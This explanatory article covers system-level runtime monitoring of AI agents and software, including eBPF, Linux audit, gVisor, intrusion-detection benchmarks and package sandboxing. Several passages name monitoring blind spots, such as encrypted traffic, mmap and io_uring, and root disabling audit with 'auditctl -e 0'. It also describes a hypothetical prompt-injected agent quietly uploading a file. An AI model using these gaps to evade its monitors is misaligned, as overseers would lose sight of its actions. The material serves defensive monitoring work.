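# Runtime monitoring of AI agents and software through system-level events

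## What a system-level monitor observes

Runtime monitoring means recording what software does while it runs and searching the record for signs of harm, whereas code review and scanning examine software before it runs. On an ordinary computer, the obvious place to make the record is the boundary between programs and the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A program can calculate in its own memory without the kernel, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or reach a server. For each such action, the program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. A monitor at this boundary records the program's dealings with everything outside it, regardless of who wrote the program or in what language.

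The idea of monitoring system records for misuse is decades old. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, dated the field from a technical report that James P. Anderson wrote about nineteen years earlier. Anderson proposed searching audit records for signs that someone was using another person's account, such as activity at odd hours, unusual volumes of data, or unusual access to programs and files. The newer interest comes from AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, read and write files, or use services. Agents write much of the code they run as they work, so nobody can review it beforehand. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor for such agents in *AgentSight* and conclude that a static analyser cannot determine what an agent will do.

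### One command, call by call

Take a hypothetical command, typed into a shell on Linux:

`curl --data-binary @notes.txt https://files.example/in`

`curl` is a common program for moving data over a network. In the following event trace (the time-ordered record of calls), it reads the file `notes.txt` and sends the contents to a server. The trace is simplified to omit the steps that load libraries, look up the server's address and set up encryption.

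```
fork()                                          = 4102
execve("/usr/bin/curl", ["curl", ...])          = 0
openat(AT_FDCWD, "notes.txt", O_RDONLY)         = 3
read(3, "Minutes of the meeting...", 4096)      = 1830
connect(5, {203.0.113.20, port 443})            = 0
sendto(5, "\27\3\3\7\353...", 2032)             = 2032
```

The shell first copies itself, creating process 4102. The copy calls `execve`, which replaces its program with `curl` but keeps the process number. A monitor can use these two kinds of event to build the process lineage, the tree of parent and child processes that links any later event to whatever started it. Next, the process calls `openat` with a path and gets back 3, a file descriptor, which is the number it will use to refer to the open file. It then fetches 1,830 bytes with `read`, connects to a numeric address and port with `connect`, and sends 2,032 bytes with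 `sendto`.

Each line of a trace gives the call's name, arguments and return value, according to the manual page *strace(1)*. Records meant for investigators also identify who was acting. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains a real example, in which a user ran `cat` on `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, a protected settings file. Linux audit, the kernel's built-in logging system, produced four linked records for the attempt to open the file. They give the process (3538), its parent (2686), the program (`/bin/cat`), the working directory, the file's full path and permissions, and the command line. They also include the result, -13 (permission denied), so a refused attempt is recorded in as much detail as a successful one. One field holds the user's login identity, which every process inherits and which stays the same when the user switches to another account.

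The raw arguments of a system call don't include the path of the file it acts on. In Red Hat's example, the first argument is `7fffd19c5592`, the memory address where the path was stored, and audit has to supply the path in a separate record. Similarly, an investigator can't tell which file `read(3, ...)` refers to unless the monitor has recorded that `openat` returned 3 for `notes.txt` in the same process. AgentSight keeps this mapping as it processes events, and gVisor (2022) lists it among the features of its monitoring interface.

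### What is missing from the record

The six lines look like a full account of an upload, but several things that an investigator would want are absent.

A monitor at the kernel boundary cannot read the content of what left the machine. The address begins with `https`, so `curl` encrypts the data inside its own process before it makes the system call. The monitor can observe the destination and the number of bytes sent, which is somewhat larger than the file because it includes the web request's header and the encryption's framing. AgentSight captures the unencrypted text by attaching probes to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, two functions in the encryption library. This works, but these probes are no longer at the system-call boundary, and they depend on which library the program uses. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, a vendor's post and therefore not a neutral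 source, acknowledges the same limit and recommends using a proxy that decrypts the traffic to inspect prompts and request bodies.

The trace also does not prove that the bytes sent were the bytes read. A real run of `curl` reads other files too, such as its certificates, and any of them could have supplied the data. Linking the `read` to the `sendto` is therefore an inference. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks the processes an agent starts, the files those processes write, and any process that later reads those files. The paper states that a mark means causal association and does not necessarily mean that data moved.

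Some activity does not produce the system calls a monitor expects. A program can have the kernel map a file into its memory and then read the file as ordinary memory, without producing a `read` event. It can also use `io_uring`, a Linux interface through which programs queue file and network operations in bulk instead of making a call for each. Cui and colleagues list both as invisible to their prototype. The `io_uring` gap is a limitation of the sensor, since Linux audit has a separate filter for those operations. But no system-call monitor can observe pure calculation, because the program needs nothing from the kernel to do it.

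The largest omission from a system-level trace is the purpose of an action. Researchers call the difference between what a trace records and what the action meant the semantic gap. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent told to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" might read files with `openat2`, then use `execve` to run a compiler and then Python for the tests. Those events don't show that the agent was fixing a bug. Zheng and colleagues add that generic system-level monitoring cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious payload.

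### Four histories for one trace

Suppose an agent was working on a developer's machine when `notes.txt` was uploaded. The developer may have asked for the upload, but any of the three things this kind of monitor is supposed to find could have produced the same six lines.

A compromised dependency is a third-party package, tool or model file that other software uses and that contains malicious behaviour. If the agent installed such a package, its installation script may have run `curl`. The monitor can trace the `curl` process back to the installer, and some packages, such as a formatting library, have little reason to contact a server during installation. An analyst can also run an earlier release and compare its behaviour.

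In a prompt injection, the agent reads a web page or document containing instructions that divert it from what its user asked. If the agent then runs `curl` to upload data, it does so with its usual rights and through its usual shell, so the lineage is identical to that of an upload the user requested. The two cases differ in whether the action matches the task, but the trace does not record the task.

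An agent may write faulty code by mistake, such as a backup script that uploads the wrong file or never stops uploading the right one. No attacker is trying to hide the fault, so crude signs such as repetition and errors can be enough to reveal it. Gregg (2014), in *strace Wow Much Syscall*, traced an ordinary directory listing and noticed that `ls` looked up `/etc/localtime` again for every line it printed. He could spot the problem from this needless repetition without needing to know what `ls` was for. The cause was an unset time-zone variable, and setting it cut a long test run from 3.562 to 2.753 seconds.

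In all four histories, the file's permissions allowed the read and no rule forbade the connection. Every call was a permitted operation, one that both the program's access rights and the monitor's policy allow, so access control did not block any of them.

### Where the sensor sits and what it costs

Linux offers several ways to collect these events, and they differ in position and in power.

| Sensor | Position | Can it refuse a call? |
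|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | In the kernel, with a separate program that writes the log | No |
| `strace`, through `ptrace` | A second process that halts the first one at its calls | `ptrace` allows it; `strace` normally just prints |
| eBPF probes | Small programs attached to chosen points in the kernel | Depends on the point; ordinary tracing probes only record |
| Linux Security Module hooks | In the kernel, where it decides whether to allow an access | Yes |
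| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program between the monitored software and the real kernel | Yes, since it carries out the calls itself |

Audit is the oldest of the kernel's own recorders in common use on servers. Grubb (2023), in *audit.rules(7)*, warns that its matching engine intercepts every system call that every program makes, so adding rules slows the whole system. Putting several calls into one rule adds little overhead, because the kernel can test for all of them with one comparison. According to Ubuntu's manual for `auditctl`, the tool that manages the rules, the kernel by default allows only 64 outstanding audit buffers, and a failure setting determines what happens when they are full. Audit does not block individual actions, and Red Hat states that it "does not provide additional security". However, it can stop the whole machine. For strict environments, Red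 Hat advises configuring it to halt the system, or switch it to single-user mode, when the disk that holds the logs fills up.

`strace`, the tool most programmers meet first, relies on `ptrace`, a debugging interface that pauses the monitored process at the start and end of each system call. In 2014, Gregg measured a deliberately bad case, a program copying data one byte at a time. It took 0.104 seconds alone and 45.96 seconds under `strace`, 442 times as long, even though he had told `strace` to report only a call that the program never made. `strace` has since gained an option that uses a kernel filter to avoid stopping for calls the user didn't ask to trace. In *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf*, pchaigno (2019) called the option experimental and noted that it could not attach to a process already running, which rules it out for much security work.

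eBPF moves the recording into the kernel. An operator loads a small program and attaches it to an event such as the start of a process or the return of a file operation. The kernel accepts the program only if its verifier can establish that the control flow is bounded and the memory accesses are valid. The program then runs at each such event, keeps its state in kernel tables and passes selected records through a buffer to an ordinary process. The monitored software does not stop to wait for that process to read them. AgentSight filters events inside the kernel, where it follows `fork` and `execve` and passes on only the events of the agent and its descendants. Agent-Warden attaches to the return of file operations, so that a failed read does not create a false link between a process and a file.

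The reported overheads are small. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2 to 3.5 percent more running time on a synthetic burst of process creation, reading, writing and renaming. The 0.2 percent figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Zheng and colleagues ran a coding agent on three tasks and found overheads of 3.4 percent for understanding a repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling. Their abstract gives the overhead as "less than 3%", which is true of the average (2.9 percent) but not of two of the three tasks. Each task had only three runs with the monitor and three without. These results are not directly comparable with Gregg's 442-fold slowdown, since his program did almost nothing except make system calls, but the gap is wide enough to make eBPF clearly preferable to `ptrace` on a busy machine.

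Linux Security Module hooks sit at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an access. SELinux and AppArmor, two established access-control systems, use these hooks, and eBPF programs can attach to them too. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of a process creating a network socket. The kernel creates the socket if the attached program returns 0, but not if it returns an error value. Another example, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers a process changing the protection on a region of its memory, and a comment in the code says the hook can either refuse the change or write an audit record.

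gVisor takes a different route. It is an application kernel: it reimplements the Linux system-call interface, file systems and networking in the language Go, and runs as an ordinary program. The sandboxed software makes its calls to gVisor, and gVisor's own introduction says that it never passes one through to the host. If a sandboxed process requests its process number, gVisor answers from its own table and the host's kernel receives no call at all. This has an awkward consequence for monitoring. Falco is an open-source threat detector that reads system calls on the host, and as InfoQ's *Open-Source Threat Detection Tool Falco Adds Support for Google gVisor* (2022) explains, it could not at first be of any use with gVisor sandboxes, because the calls never got down to where Falco was listening. The remedy was to record inside gVisor. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points for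 all system calls, which gVisor streams to a separate process outside the sandbox.

Interposing a second kernel slows every call. gVisor (2021) reported that the trivial request for a process number took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, or 236 with a common protection against processor flaws switched on. In gVisor, the same request took 830 nanoseconds using the processor's virtualisation features and 6,249 using `ptrace`. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, introduced Systrap, a faster replacement for the `ptrace` version that is now the default. A filter turns each call into a signal within the process, and a handler there leaves the request in memory shared with gVisor. Where the machine code has a familiar pattern, gVisor overwrites the call instruction with a direct jump, which avoids the signal. The remaining slowdown is proportional to how often a program makes calls. Bogomolov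 says compilation and the Redis database make many calls, while video encoding makes few. Current numbers are hard to find. When Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, asked why his measurements did not match the published ones, Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and predated Systrap.

### Observing, detecting, blocking

All of these sensors observe, meaning they can produce an event trace. Detection also requires a rule, a statistical model or a person to identify something wrong in the trace. Axelsson distinguishes anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or computer, from policy detection, which flags what someone has declared undesirable in advance. Many later anomaly detectors examine sequences or graphs of calls. Blocking means refusing an operation before it takes effect.

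The later a monitor evaluates an operation, the more evidence it has and the less it can block. Linux audit evaluates its rules when a call is finishing, and Agent-Warden is designed to wait for the result, so both can record whether the operation succeeded but neither can prevent it. A security hook runs before the operation and can block it, but has less information. In the `curl` example, nothing about the `openat` of `notes.txt` points to an upload. A monitor could refuse the `connect`, but only if it has kept a record of what the process has already read and has a rule about it. The evidence is most complete once `sendto` has returned, but by then the notes have been sent. A false refusal also does more harm than a false alert, because it breaks somebody's work rather than just wasting an analyst's time.

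Nearly all of this assumes that the Linux kernel, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads the monitor are sound, and that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. Cui and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly. They are reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user's rights, but much weaker for one that runs as root, the administrator account, because root can switch audit off with a single command (`auditctl -e 0`). A program that exploits a kernel bug attacks the component that keeps the record. gVisor's developers built it to defend against such bugs. In their monitoring documentation, they assume that an attacker has already taken over gVisor's main component, and they require the receiving process to validate the data it receives.

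### Measuring a detector

Evaluations of detectors often report three measures. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The third measure, AUROC, is the area under this curve and summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

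None of the three says how many alerts are worth reading, because that depends on how rare attacks are. Consider a hypothetical company with 10,000 agent sessions, 10 of which contain an attack, and a detector with full recall and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags all 10 attacks. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,990 harmless sessions, which is about 500. The share of alerts that are real is

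10 / (10 + 499.5) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent, and an analyst would go through some fifty false alerts for each true one. The AUROC of this detector is at least 0.95, which in a table of results would look excellent. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Improving recall cannot help, since it is already perfect.

The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is the failure to account for how rare the thing sought is. He imagined a small installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching about ten records. With full recall and one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two thirds of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, the security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and two true ones, so only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson thought the officer would soon stop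 looking. He admitted that his figures for how often intrusions occur were subjective.

His rates are per event, while the 5 percent above is per session, which makes a large difference. In one test, Zheng and colleagues recorded 521 events in a single agent session. If a detector judged each event separately and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, with independent errors, it would raise at least one false alert in about 41 percent of harmless sessions of that length.

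## Detecting intrusions from sequences and graphs of system calls

Stephanie Forrest and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, tried detecting anomalies using only the order of a program's system calls, not their arguments. They ran programs such as the mail server sendmail under normal conditions and recorded which calls followed which within a short sliding window. Attacks on the same programs produced combinations that were missing from the record. The 1996 version stored pairs of calls. The group later stored whole windows, which are easier to work through by hand.

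### Counting unfamiliar windows

Take a small file server. To handle one request, it accepts a connection, reads the request, opens a file, reads it, closes it, writes the reply, closes the connection and waits for the next visitor:

`accept, read, open, read, close, write, close, accept`

A window of three calls, moved along one call at a time, gives six windows, and the detector stores them all:

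```
accept  read   open
read    open   read
open    read   close
read    close  write
close   write  close
write   close  accept
```

Now suppose a malicious request tricks the server into running a shell command. The server forks a child process where it would have opened a file, and reads the child's output:

`accept, read, fork, read, close, write, close, accept`

Only the third call has changed, but the three windows that contain it are all missing from the stored set, so the mismatch count is 3 out of 6.

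A harmless request for a file that does not exist produces the same share of mismatches as the attack. The `open` fails, so the server skips reading the file and sends an error message, which gives the trace `accept, read, open, write, close, accept`. Two of the trace's four windows (`read, open, write` and `open, write, close`) are unfamiliar. More training solves this particular problem, since one such request during training would add both windows to the set. A server that handles a few kinds of request soon stops producing new windows.

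More training does not help the detector catch a request for `/etc/passwd` in place of a public page. If the server returns the file, it makes the original eight calls in the same order, and the mismatch count is zero because the detector never recorded which file the server opened. An attacker who knows the stored set can also choose calls that match it, a tactic covered later under attacks that use only permitted operations.

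### What the public datasets added

Researchers at the Australian Defence Force Academy released ADFA-LD in 2013 to replace test data from the 1990s with a more modern, common test for sequence detectors. They recorded an Ubuntu Linux server and published 833 normal traces for training, another 4,372 for testing, and 746 attack traces. The attacks included password guessing and a web shell (a planted page through which an attacker runs commands). But the traces contain only call numbers, so a detector tested on ADFA-LD also can't tell `/etc/passwd` from a public page.

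LID-DS, which researchers in Leipzig published a few years later and extended in 2021, keeps the arguments, return values, times, and process and thread identifiers. The thread identifiers matter because, when a server handles two requests at once, their calls interleave in the log and create windows that neither request produced alone. A detector can separate the threads before forming windows only if the log includes their identifiers.

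Restoring arguments and threads lets a detector examine a single program quite closely, but many intrusions involve several programs and can take hours or days. If a window of calls were long enough to span that time, nearly every window would look new.

### Joining distant events in a graph

*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) proposed looking for intrusions in provenance graphs instead. In such a graph the nodes are processes, files and network endpoints, and the edges are the recorded interactions between them. Here are five events from a hypothetical intrusion:

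| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | `nginx`, a web server, receives data from 203.0.113.20 |
| 09:02 | `nginx` writes the file `/tmp/upd` |
| 14:47 | The system runs `/tmp/upd`, creating the process `upd` |
| 14:47 | `upd` reads `/etc/passwd` |
| 14:48 | `upd` sends data to 198.51.100.7 |

With arrows pointing the way that data or control may have moved, the graph is:

```
203.0.113.20 --> nginx --> /tmp/upd --> upd --> 198.51.100.7

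^

|
                                    /etc/passwd
```

Nearly six hours of other activity separate the second event from the third, and the two halves of the attack involve different processes. In the graph, `/tmp/upd` links the two halves, so an analyst who starts from the suspicious upload at 14:48 can follow the arrows back to the connection at 09:02 without reading the other activity in between.

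A real `nginx` process may have received thousands of connections before it wrote that file, and each is a possible cause. Researchers call this problem dependence explosion. The arrows also show only that influence was possible, as with the `read` and `sendto` in the earlier `curl` trace.

Detectors that use graphs still need a model of normal behaviour. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a simple detector called Velox. It turns the text attached to the two ends of an edge (file paths, command lines, addresses) into vectors and trains a small neural network on attack-free logs to predict which system call joins them. The anomaly score is the prediction error. The usual loss for this kind of task is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, so a call predicted at 90 percent scores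 about 0.1 and a call predicted at 1 percent scores 4.6. If `nginx` normally only reads under `/tmp`, a write there gets a high score. Velox sets its threshold automatically on a validation set. Orthrus, a heavier system from the same group, adds a graph neural network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and with their recent history.

### What happened when researchers compared the detectors

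Papers on graph detectors often report near-perfect results. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of these detectors in one framework to compare them on equal terms. The data came from exercises organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a red team attacked monitored computers. Six of the nine datasets cover three recording systems (Cadets, Theia and Clearscope) in two exercises, E3 and E5, and the other three cover hosts from a separate release, OpTC. The experiments took 453 days of computation, according to the paper's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*.

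Much of the earlier success came from generous labelling. Some evaluations counted every node within two steps of an attack node as malicious, so a detector could score well by flagging a whole neighbourhood, even if that left an analyst with thousands of items to read. The group checked the data by hand against DARPA's reports and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset. They also introduced attack detection precision (ADP), which combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with the share of attacks that have at least one correctly flagged node. ADP is the area under the curve formed by plotting these two values at each threshold, and it equals 1 if the detector finds every attack with no false alerts.

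Only Orthrus and Velox found all three attacks in E3 Cadets with high precision, and Velox needed much less time and memory. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* claims in its abstract that the simple network achieves state-of-the-art detection on "five of seven DARPA datasets", although its appendix lists nine. The claim is also based on each system's best run. Retraining a system from scratch gave significantly different results, so an operator who trains it once may not get the published performance.

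If a small network that reads names can match a graph neural network, the names alone may be enough. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* with a plain allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in training. They set the learned detectors' thresholds without looking at the test period. The allowlist had the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on all four E3 datasets they used, but its scores were still low, ranging from 0.006 to 0.273.

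The same results show that a single measure can be misleading. On Cadets, 88 percent of Velox's alerts were correct, but its F1 was 0.007, so it found only roughly 0.4 percent of the attack processes. That may be enough to alert somebody, but it is far too little to reconstruct the attack. The base-rate problem explains how a detector called Magic could have an AUROC of 0.997 on the Trace dataset yet recover practically no attack processes at its chosen threshold.

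Graph structure helped on Theia, where the logs fill in 87 percent of the descriptive fields. A graph model that Guerra and colleagues built for the study ranked attack processes there far better than the other learned systems. At its preset threshold, its F1 was close to the allowlist's (0.251 against 0.273), and its false-positive rate was 0.01 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for the allowlist. On Cadets, only 24 percent of the fields are filled in and nearly 225,000 processes share 130 distinct command strings, with `sleep` and `top` among the most common, so a detector can't learn much about normal work from the logs. Bilot and Pasquier also relay the criticism that DARPA's background activity is synthetic and its attacks are conspicuous.

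So we can't tell from these benchmarks whether graph learning is worth the resources it uses. They do show that an unfamiliar program name was a strong clue in 2018, but an attacker can remove that clue by using a program that is already installed. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) leaves names, paths and addresses out of its detector for a similar reason and relies on the types and timing of each node's actions. It reports an average F1 of 0.96 in its own tests. That result needs an independent check, because scores in this field change a lot when someone else fixes the labels and thresholds.

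### Language models as detectors

A large language model already has general knowledge of attack techniques, so it can assess a log without first learning from the machine that produced it. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on recordings from DARPA E3, DARPA E5 and NodLink, a simulated company network.

The raw logs are too long for a model's input, so the researchers kept only the known period of the attack from each log, plus an equal length of time before and after it. The model first picks out suspicious command lines. Software then builds a graph of the processes, files and connections within a few steps of those commands. The model examines the graph, describes the attack and lists the entities involved. By default, the answer is a majority vote over three attempts.

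The table gives results for a strong model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a cheap one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a model's verdicts agree with the true labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Recording | Malicious events / all events | Opus precision | Opus MCC | Flash precision | Flash MCC |
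|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 Cadets | 52 / 39,198 | 0.694 | 0.602 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| E3 Theia | 64 / 121,263 | 0.857 | 0.283 | 0.500 | 0.177 |
| E3 Trace | 4 / 106,395 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| E5 Cadets | 18 / 83,323 | 0.280 | 0.404 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| E5 Theia | 56 / 112,741 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| E5 Trace | 3 / 61,892 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.200 | 0.447 |
| NodLink HW17 | 16 / 481 | 0.700 | 0.542 | 0.400 | 0.573 |
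| NodLink HW20 | 43 / 1,217 | 0.714 | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.328 |
| NodLink WIN10 | 136 / 2,411 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.522 | 0.341 |

The table does not include recall, but readers can estimate it because MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall when attacks are very rare. This gives a recall of about 9 percent for Opus on E3 Theia and about 6 percent for GPT-4.1, which had perfect precision there. On E5 Theia, Flash had a false-positive rate of only 0.389 percent, but its precision was 0.009, so an analyst would read about 110 false alerts for each true one.

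The Trace results deserve little weight. One model had perfect precision on E3 Trace but an MCC of 0.073, which implies a recall of about half a percent. If the recording has only four malicious events, detecting even one would give a recall of 25%, so the scoring must count something other than the events listed.

Sun and colleagues also quote average precision for the trained graph detectors. On E3, Velox scores 0.85 and Orthrus 0.66; on E5, they score 0.12 and 0.43. The equivalent averages for the language model Opus are 0.85 on E3 and 0.33 on E5. Opus therefore looks competitive, but the comparison is loose because the graph detectors first trained on attack-free logs from the same machines, while the language models got windows already cut around an attack. In real use, nobody knows where to cut, and most days contain no attack. HIDBench does not measure how often a model would falsely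 report an attack on such days.

The recordings and their documentation have also been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Sun and colleagues kept dataset names out of the prompts and found no sign of memorised labels when they read the outputs. They also argue that poor results on E5 point to real reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because a model could have memorised the better-known E3 material but not E5. Cost would also limit continuous use. Opus cost $7.85 per file on E5 Cadets, compared with $0.01 for Flash. The researchers conclude that current models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to primary detection.

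Even for investigation, general knowledge is a poor substitute for knowledge of the particular machine. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports that OCR-APT produced with a language model. The reports described `vmstat`, a standard tool for checking memory and processor use, as reconnaissance, and a routine package-backup script as "Fileless execution, privilege escalation, and persistence". In their own system, giving a model baselines of normal activity from the target environment improved its reports more than any other part of the system did.

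### Normal for what?

A baseline works if the system keeps behaving as it did when the baseline was recorded. The file server above meets this condition fairly well. Its code is fixed between upgrades, its requests fall into a few types, and its operator knows when an upgrade happens and can retrain the baseline afterward.

Activity on ordinary computers is less repetitive than in DARPA's E3 data. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five graph detectors on data from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. They first measured how much of each process's log was new compared with earlier activity. In the E3 data, over 96 percent of processes had less than 20 percent unfamiliar records, compared with about 65 percent on a real machine, where about one process in five had only unfamiliar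 records. Where harmless activity kept changing, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23 percent with no attack present. Their remedy cut the rate from about 25 to about 10 percent, still twice the rate in the earlier example of the company with 10,000 sessions.

Baselines also transferred poorly between machines. When the researchers trained the detectors on a real user's Windows computer and tested them on a Windows sandbox, the mean AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60. It fell to 0.49, about chance, when they trained on a Linux sandbox and tested on the Windows one. When they trained on the Windows sandbox and tested on the Linux one, the mean rose from 0.51 to 0.64. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned more about harmless activity from the more varied Windows data.

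Their explanation for the first fall, which matters most for agents, is that the real user had downloaded files and opened network connections just as the attacker did, so training on the user's activity made the attack look more ordinary. Broadening the baseline reduces false alarms on harmless new behaviour but can also make attacks look normal. This trade-off is especially difficult for an AI agent, because its behaviour depends on the request. It may fix a test in the morning and convert a folder of videos in the afternoon, using different programs, files and servers. It also writes and runs scripts, and an allowlist of known paths would flag each new script it executes directly. Xiao and colleagues studied computers used by people, so applying their results to agents is an inference, but agents seem likely to vary at least as much.

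Some restrictions apply whatever the agent's task. For example, it should not need to read the user's private SSH keys, load a kernel module or switch off the audit system. A monitor can flag these actions without having learned what the agent normally does. In Axelsson's terms, this is policy detection rather than anomaly detection. The program that runs the agent also behaves fairly consistently, since it contacts the same model provider and starts commands in the same way each time. An operator could learn a baseline for that program and use other rules for the commands it starts.

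The tools an agent uses also behave consistently. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) defines normal behaviour by the identity of each process, file or socket instead of by its broad type. Both `cat` and `nginx` are processes, but `cat` typically reads files and `nginx` uses the network. A `cat` process that opened a network connection would be suspicious during any task.

This reply is sound but limited, and it makes a better starting point for monitoring agents than one learned profile of everything an agent does. It is weakest for general-purpose tools such as `python` and `bash`, which agents use constantly. These tools can do almost anything, so their names predict little about their behaviour. Some legitimate requests also break an invariant, such as a user's request for help setting up SSH keys. The upload of `notes.txt` breaks no invariant, so judging it requires context that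 the label-passing systems for agents, described later, try to supply.

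## Running packages and model files under observation before use

Installing a package is a much narrower task than most of what an AI agent does. The installer downloads an archive, unpacks it, builds it if necessary and copies the files into place. A Python package can include a setup script that runs during installation with the user's rights, so malicious code can first run at this point. An operator can therefore install an unfamiliar package on a spare machine, record the system calls and compare them with those of other installations before anyone uses the package for real work. The monitor doesn't have to block malicious actions before they do harm, because the spare machine holds nothing worth stealing.

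### Two minutes on a Raspberry Pi

*DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind for packages on PyPI, Python's main public package registry. The test used 16 Raspberry Pi computers on a private network. For each package, a script copied the archive to one of the machines, created a fresh Python environment, started four eBPF tracing tools and ran `pip install`. The tools recorded for 120 seconds, covering the installation and a short period after it. The script then collected the traces and deleted the package.

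The researchers reduced each recording to 36 features. They started with 62 candidates and dropped 22 that were strongly correlated with others, then four that contributed little to any classifier. The table groups the 36 by what they measure and gives the best classifier's accuracy with each group alone.

| Group | Features | What they record | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call sequences | 10 | Short runs of calls, such as creating a network socket and listening on it | 94.6% |
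| Directories opened | 7 | Accesses to `/root`, `/tmp`, `/etc`, home directories and others | 93.6% |
| File reads and writes | 5 | Which processes read and wrote, and how much | 92.0% |
| Call categories | 6 | File, network, process, timing, security and input/output calls | 88.5% |
| Network connections | 5 | Addresses, ports and stages of each connection | 83.7% |
| Dependencies | 3 | Direct, indirect and total packages installed | 69.5% |
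| All together | 36 | | 96.0% |

The paper's "resource usage" feature refers to the file reads and writes in the third row, not processor time or memory. The call sequences resemble Forrest's windows, but DySec was trained on labelled examples of both harmless and malicious packages.

Mehedi and colleagues used a dataset of 14,271 packages, 7,127 of them malicious. They took the malicious packages from security blogs, threat feeds and third-party collections, checked them with VirusTotal (a service that combines many vendors' scanners) and confirmed that PyPI no longer offered them. For the harmless half, they looked for PyPI packages with similar names. They trained four kinds of classifier on 70 percent of the data, tuned them on 15 percent and tested them on the remaining 15 percent. The best was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees, each at most eight questions deep, voted on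 the answer.

The forest had an accuracy of 95.99 percent and an AUROC of 0.994. It missed 52 of roughly 1,070 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 34 of roughly 1,070 harmless ones, so its recall was about 95 percent and its false-positive rate about 3.2 percent. Mehedi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent because they divide the 34 false alarms by all 2,141 test packages, including the malicious ones.

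They also rebuilt an existing method that examines package files without running them, and it performed almost as well as DySec. Its best version was 95.32 percent accurate and missed 42 malicious packages, fewer than DySec's forest did, but it raised 58 false alarms. The abstract's claim that DySec cut missed attacks by 78.65 percent relative to static analysis appears to come from a smaller second test, in which DySec's forest missed 19 packages and the static method's single decision tree missed 89. The static method's forest missed 70 in that test.

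The second test is still more informative about new attacks. It used 500 popular packages and 500 recently disclosed malicious ones, none of which the classifiers had seen in training. By PyPI's labels, DySec's random forest wrongly flagged 13 of the popular packages, and all four classifiers seem to have flagged 11 of those. The researchers inspected the 11 by hand, judged six to be malicious and reported them, and PyPI removed four.

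The maintainers disputed the other two. `PySocks` routes traffic through a proxy, which is what its users install it for, and `escposprinter` bundles NetCat, a networking tool that administrators and attackers both use. It is hard to justify counting either package as malicious on behaviour alone. The recording correctly shows proxy traffic, but the semantic gap remains because it doesn't show whether the person installing the package expects that traffic, which is what matters.

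### Reusing the recordings

*QUT-DV25* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset the same group released from its recordings, which has the same number of packages and 36 features. The researchers labelled a package malicious if at least two of three outside sources did so, and harmless only if all three agreed. People inspected the rest. To choose the recording time, the researchers watched 64 high-risk packages for between 60 and 600 seconds and saw no new behaviour after 120 seconds.

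Mehedi and colleagues' random forest matched the earlier result, with a recall of 95.26 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.23 percent. In the text, they instead quote a recall of 96.36 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.74 percent, but no single classifier achieved both. According to their table, the recall came from a support vector machine and the false-positive rate from a decision tree. Two neural networks did slightly worse than the random forest and took over 5,000 seconds to train, compared with half a second for the forest.

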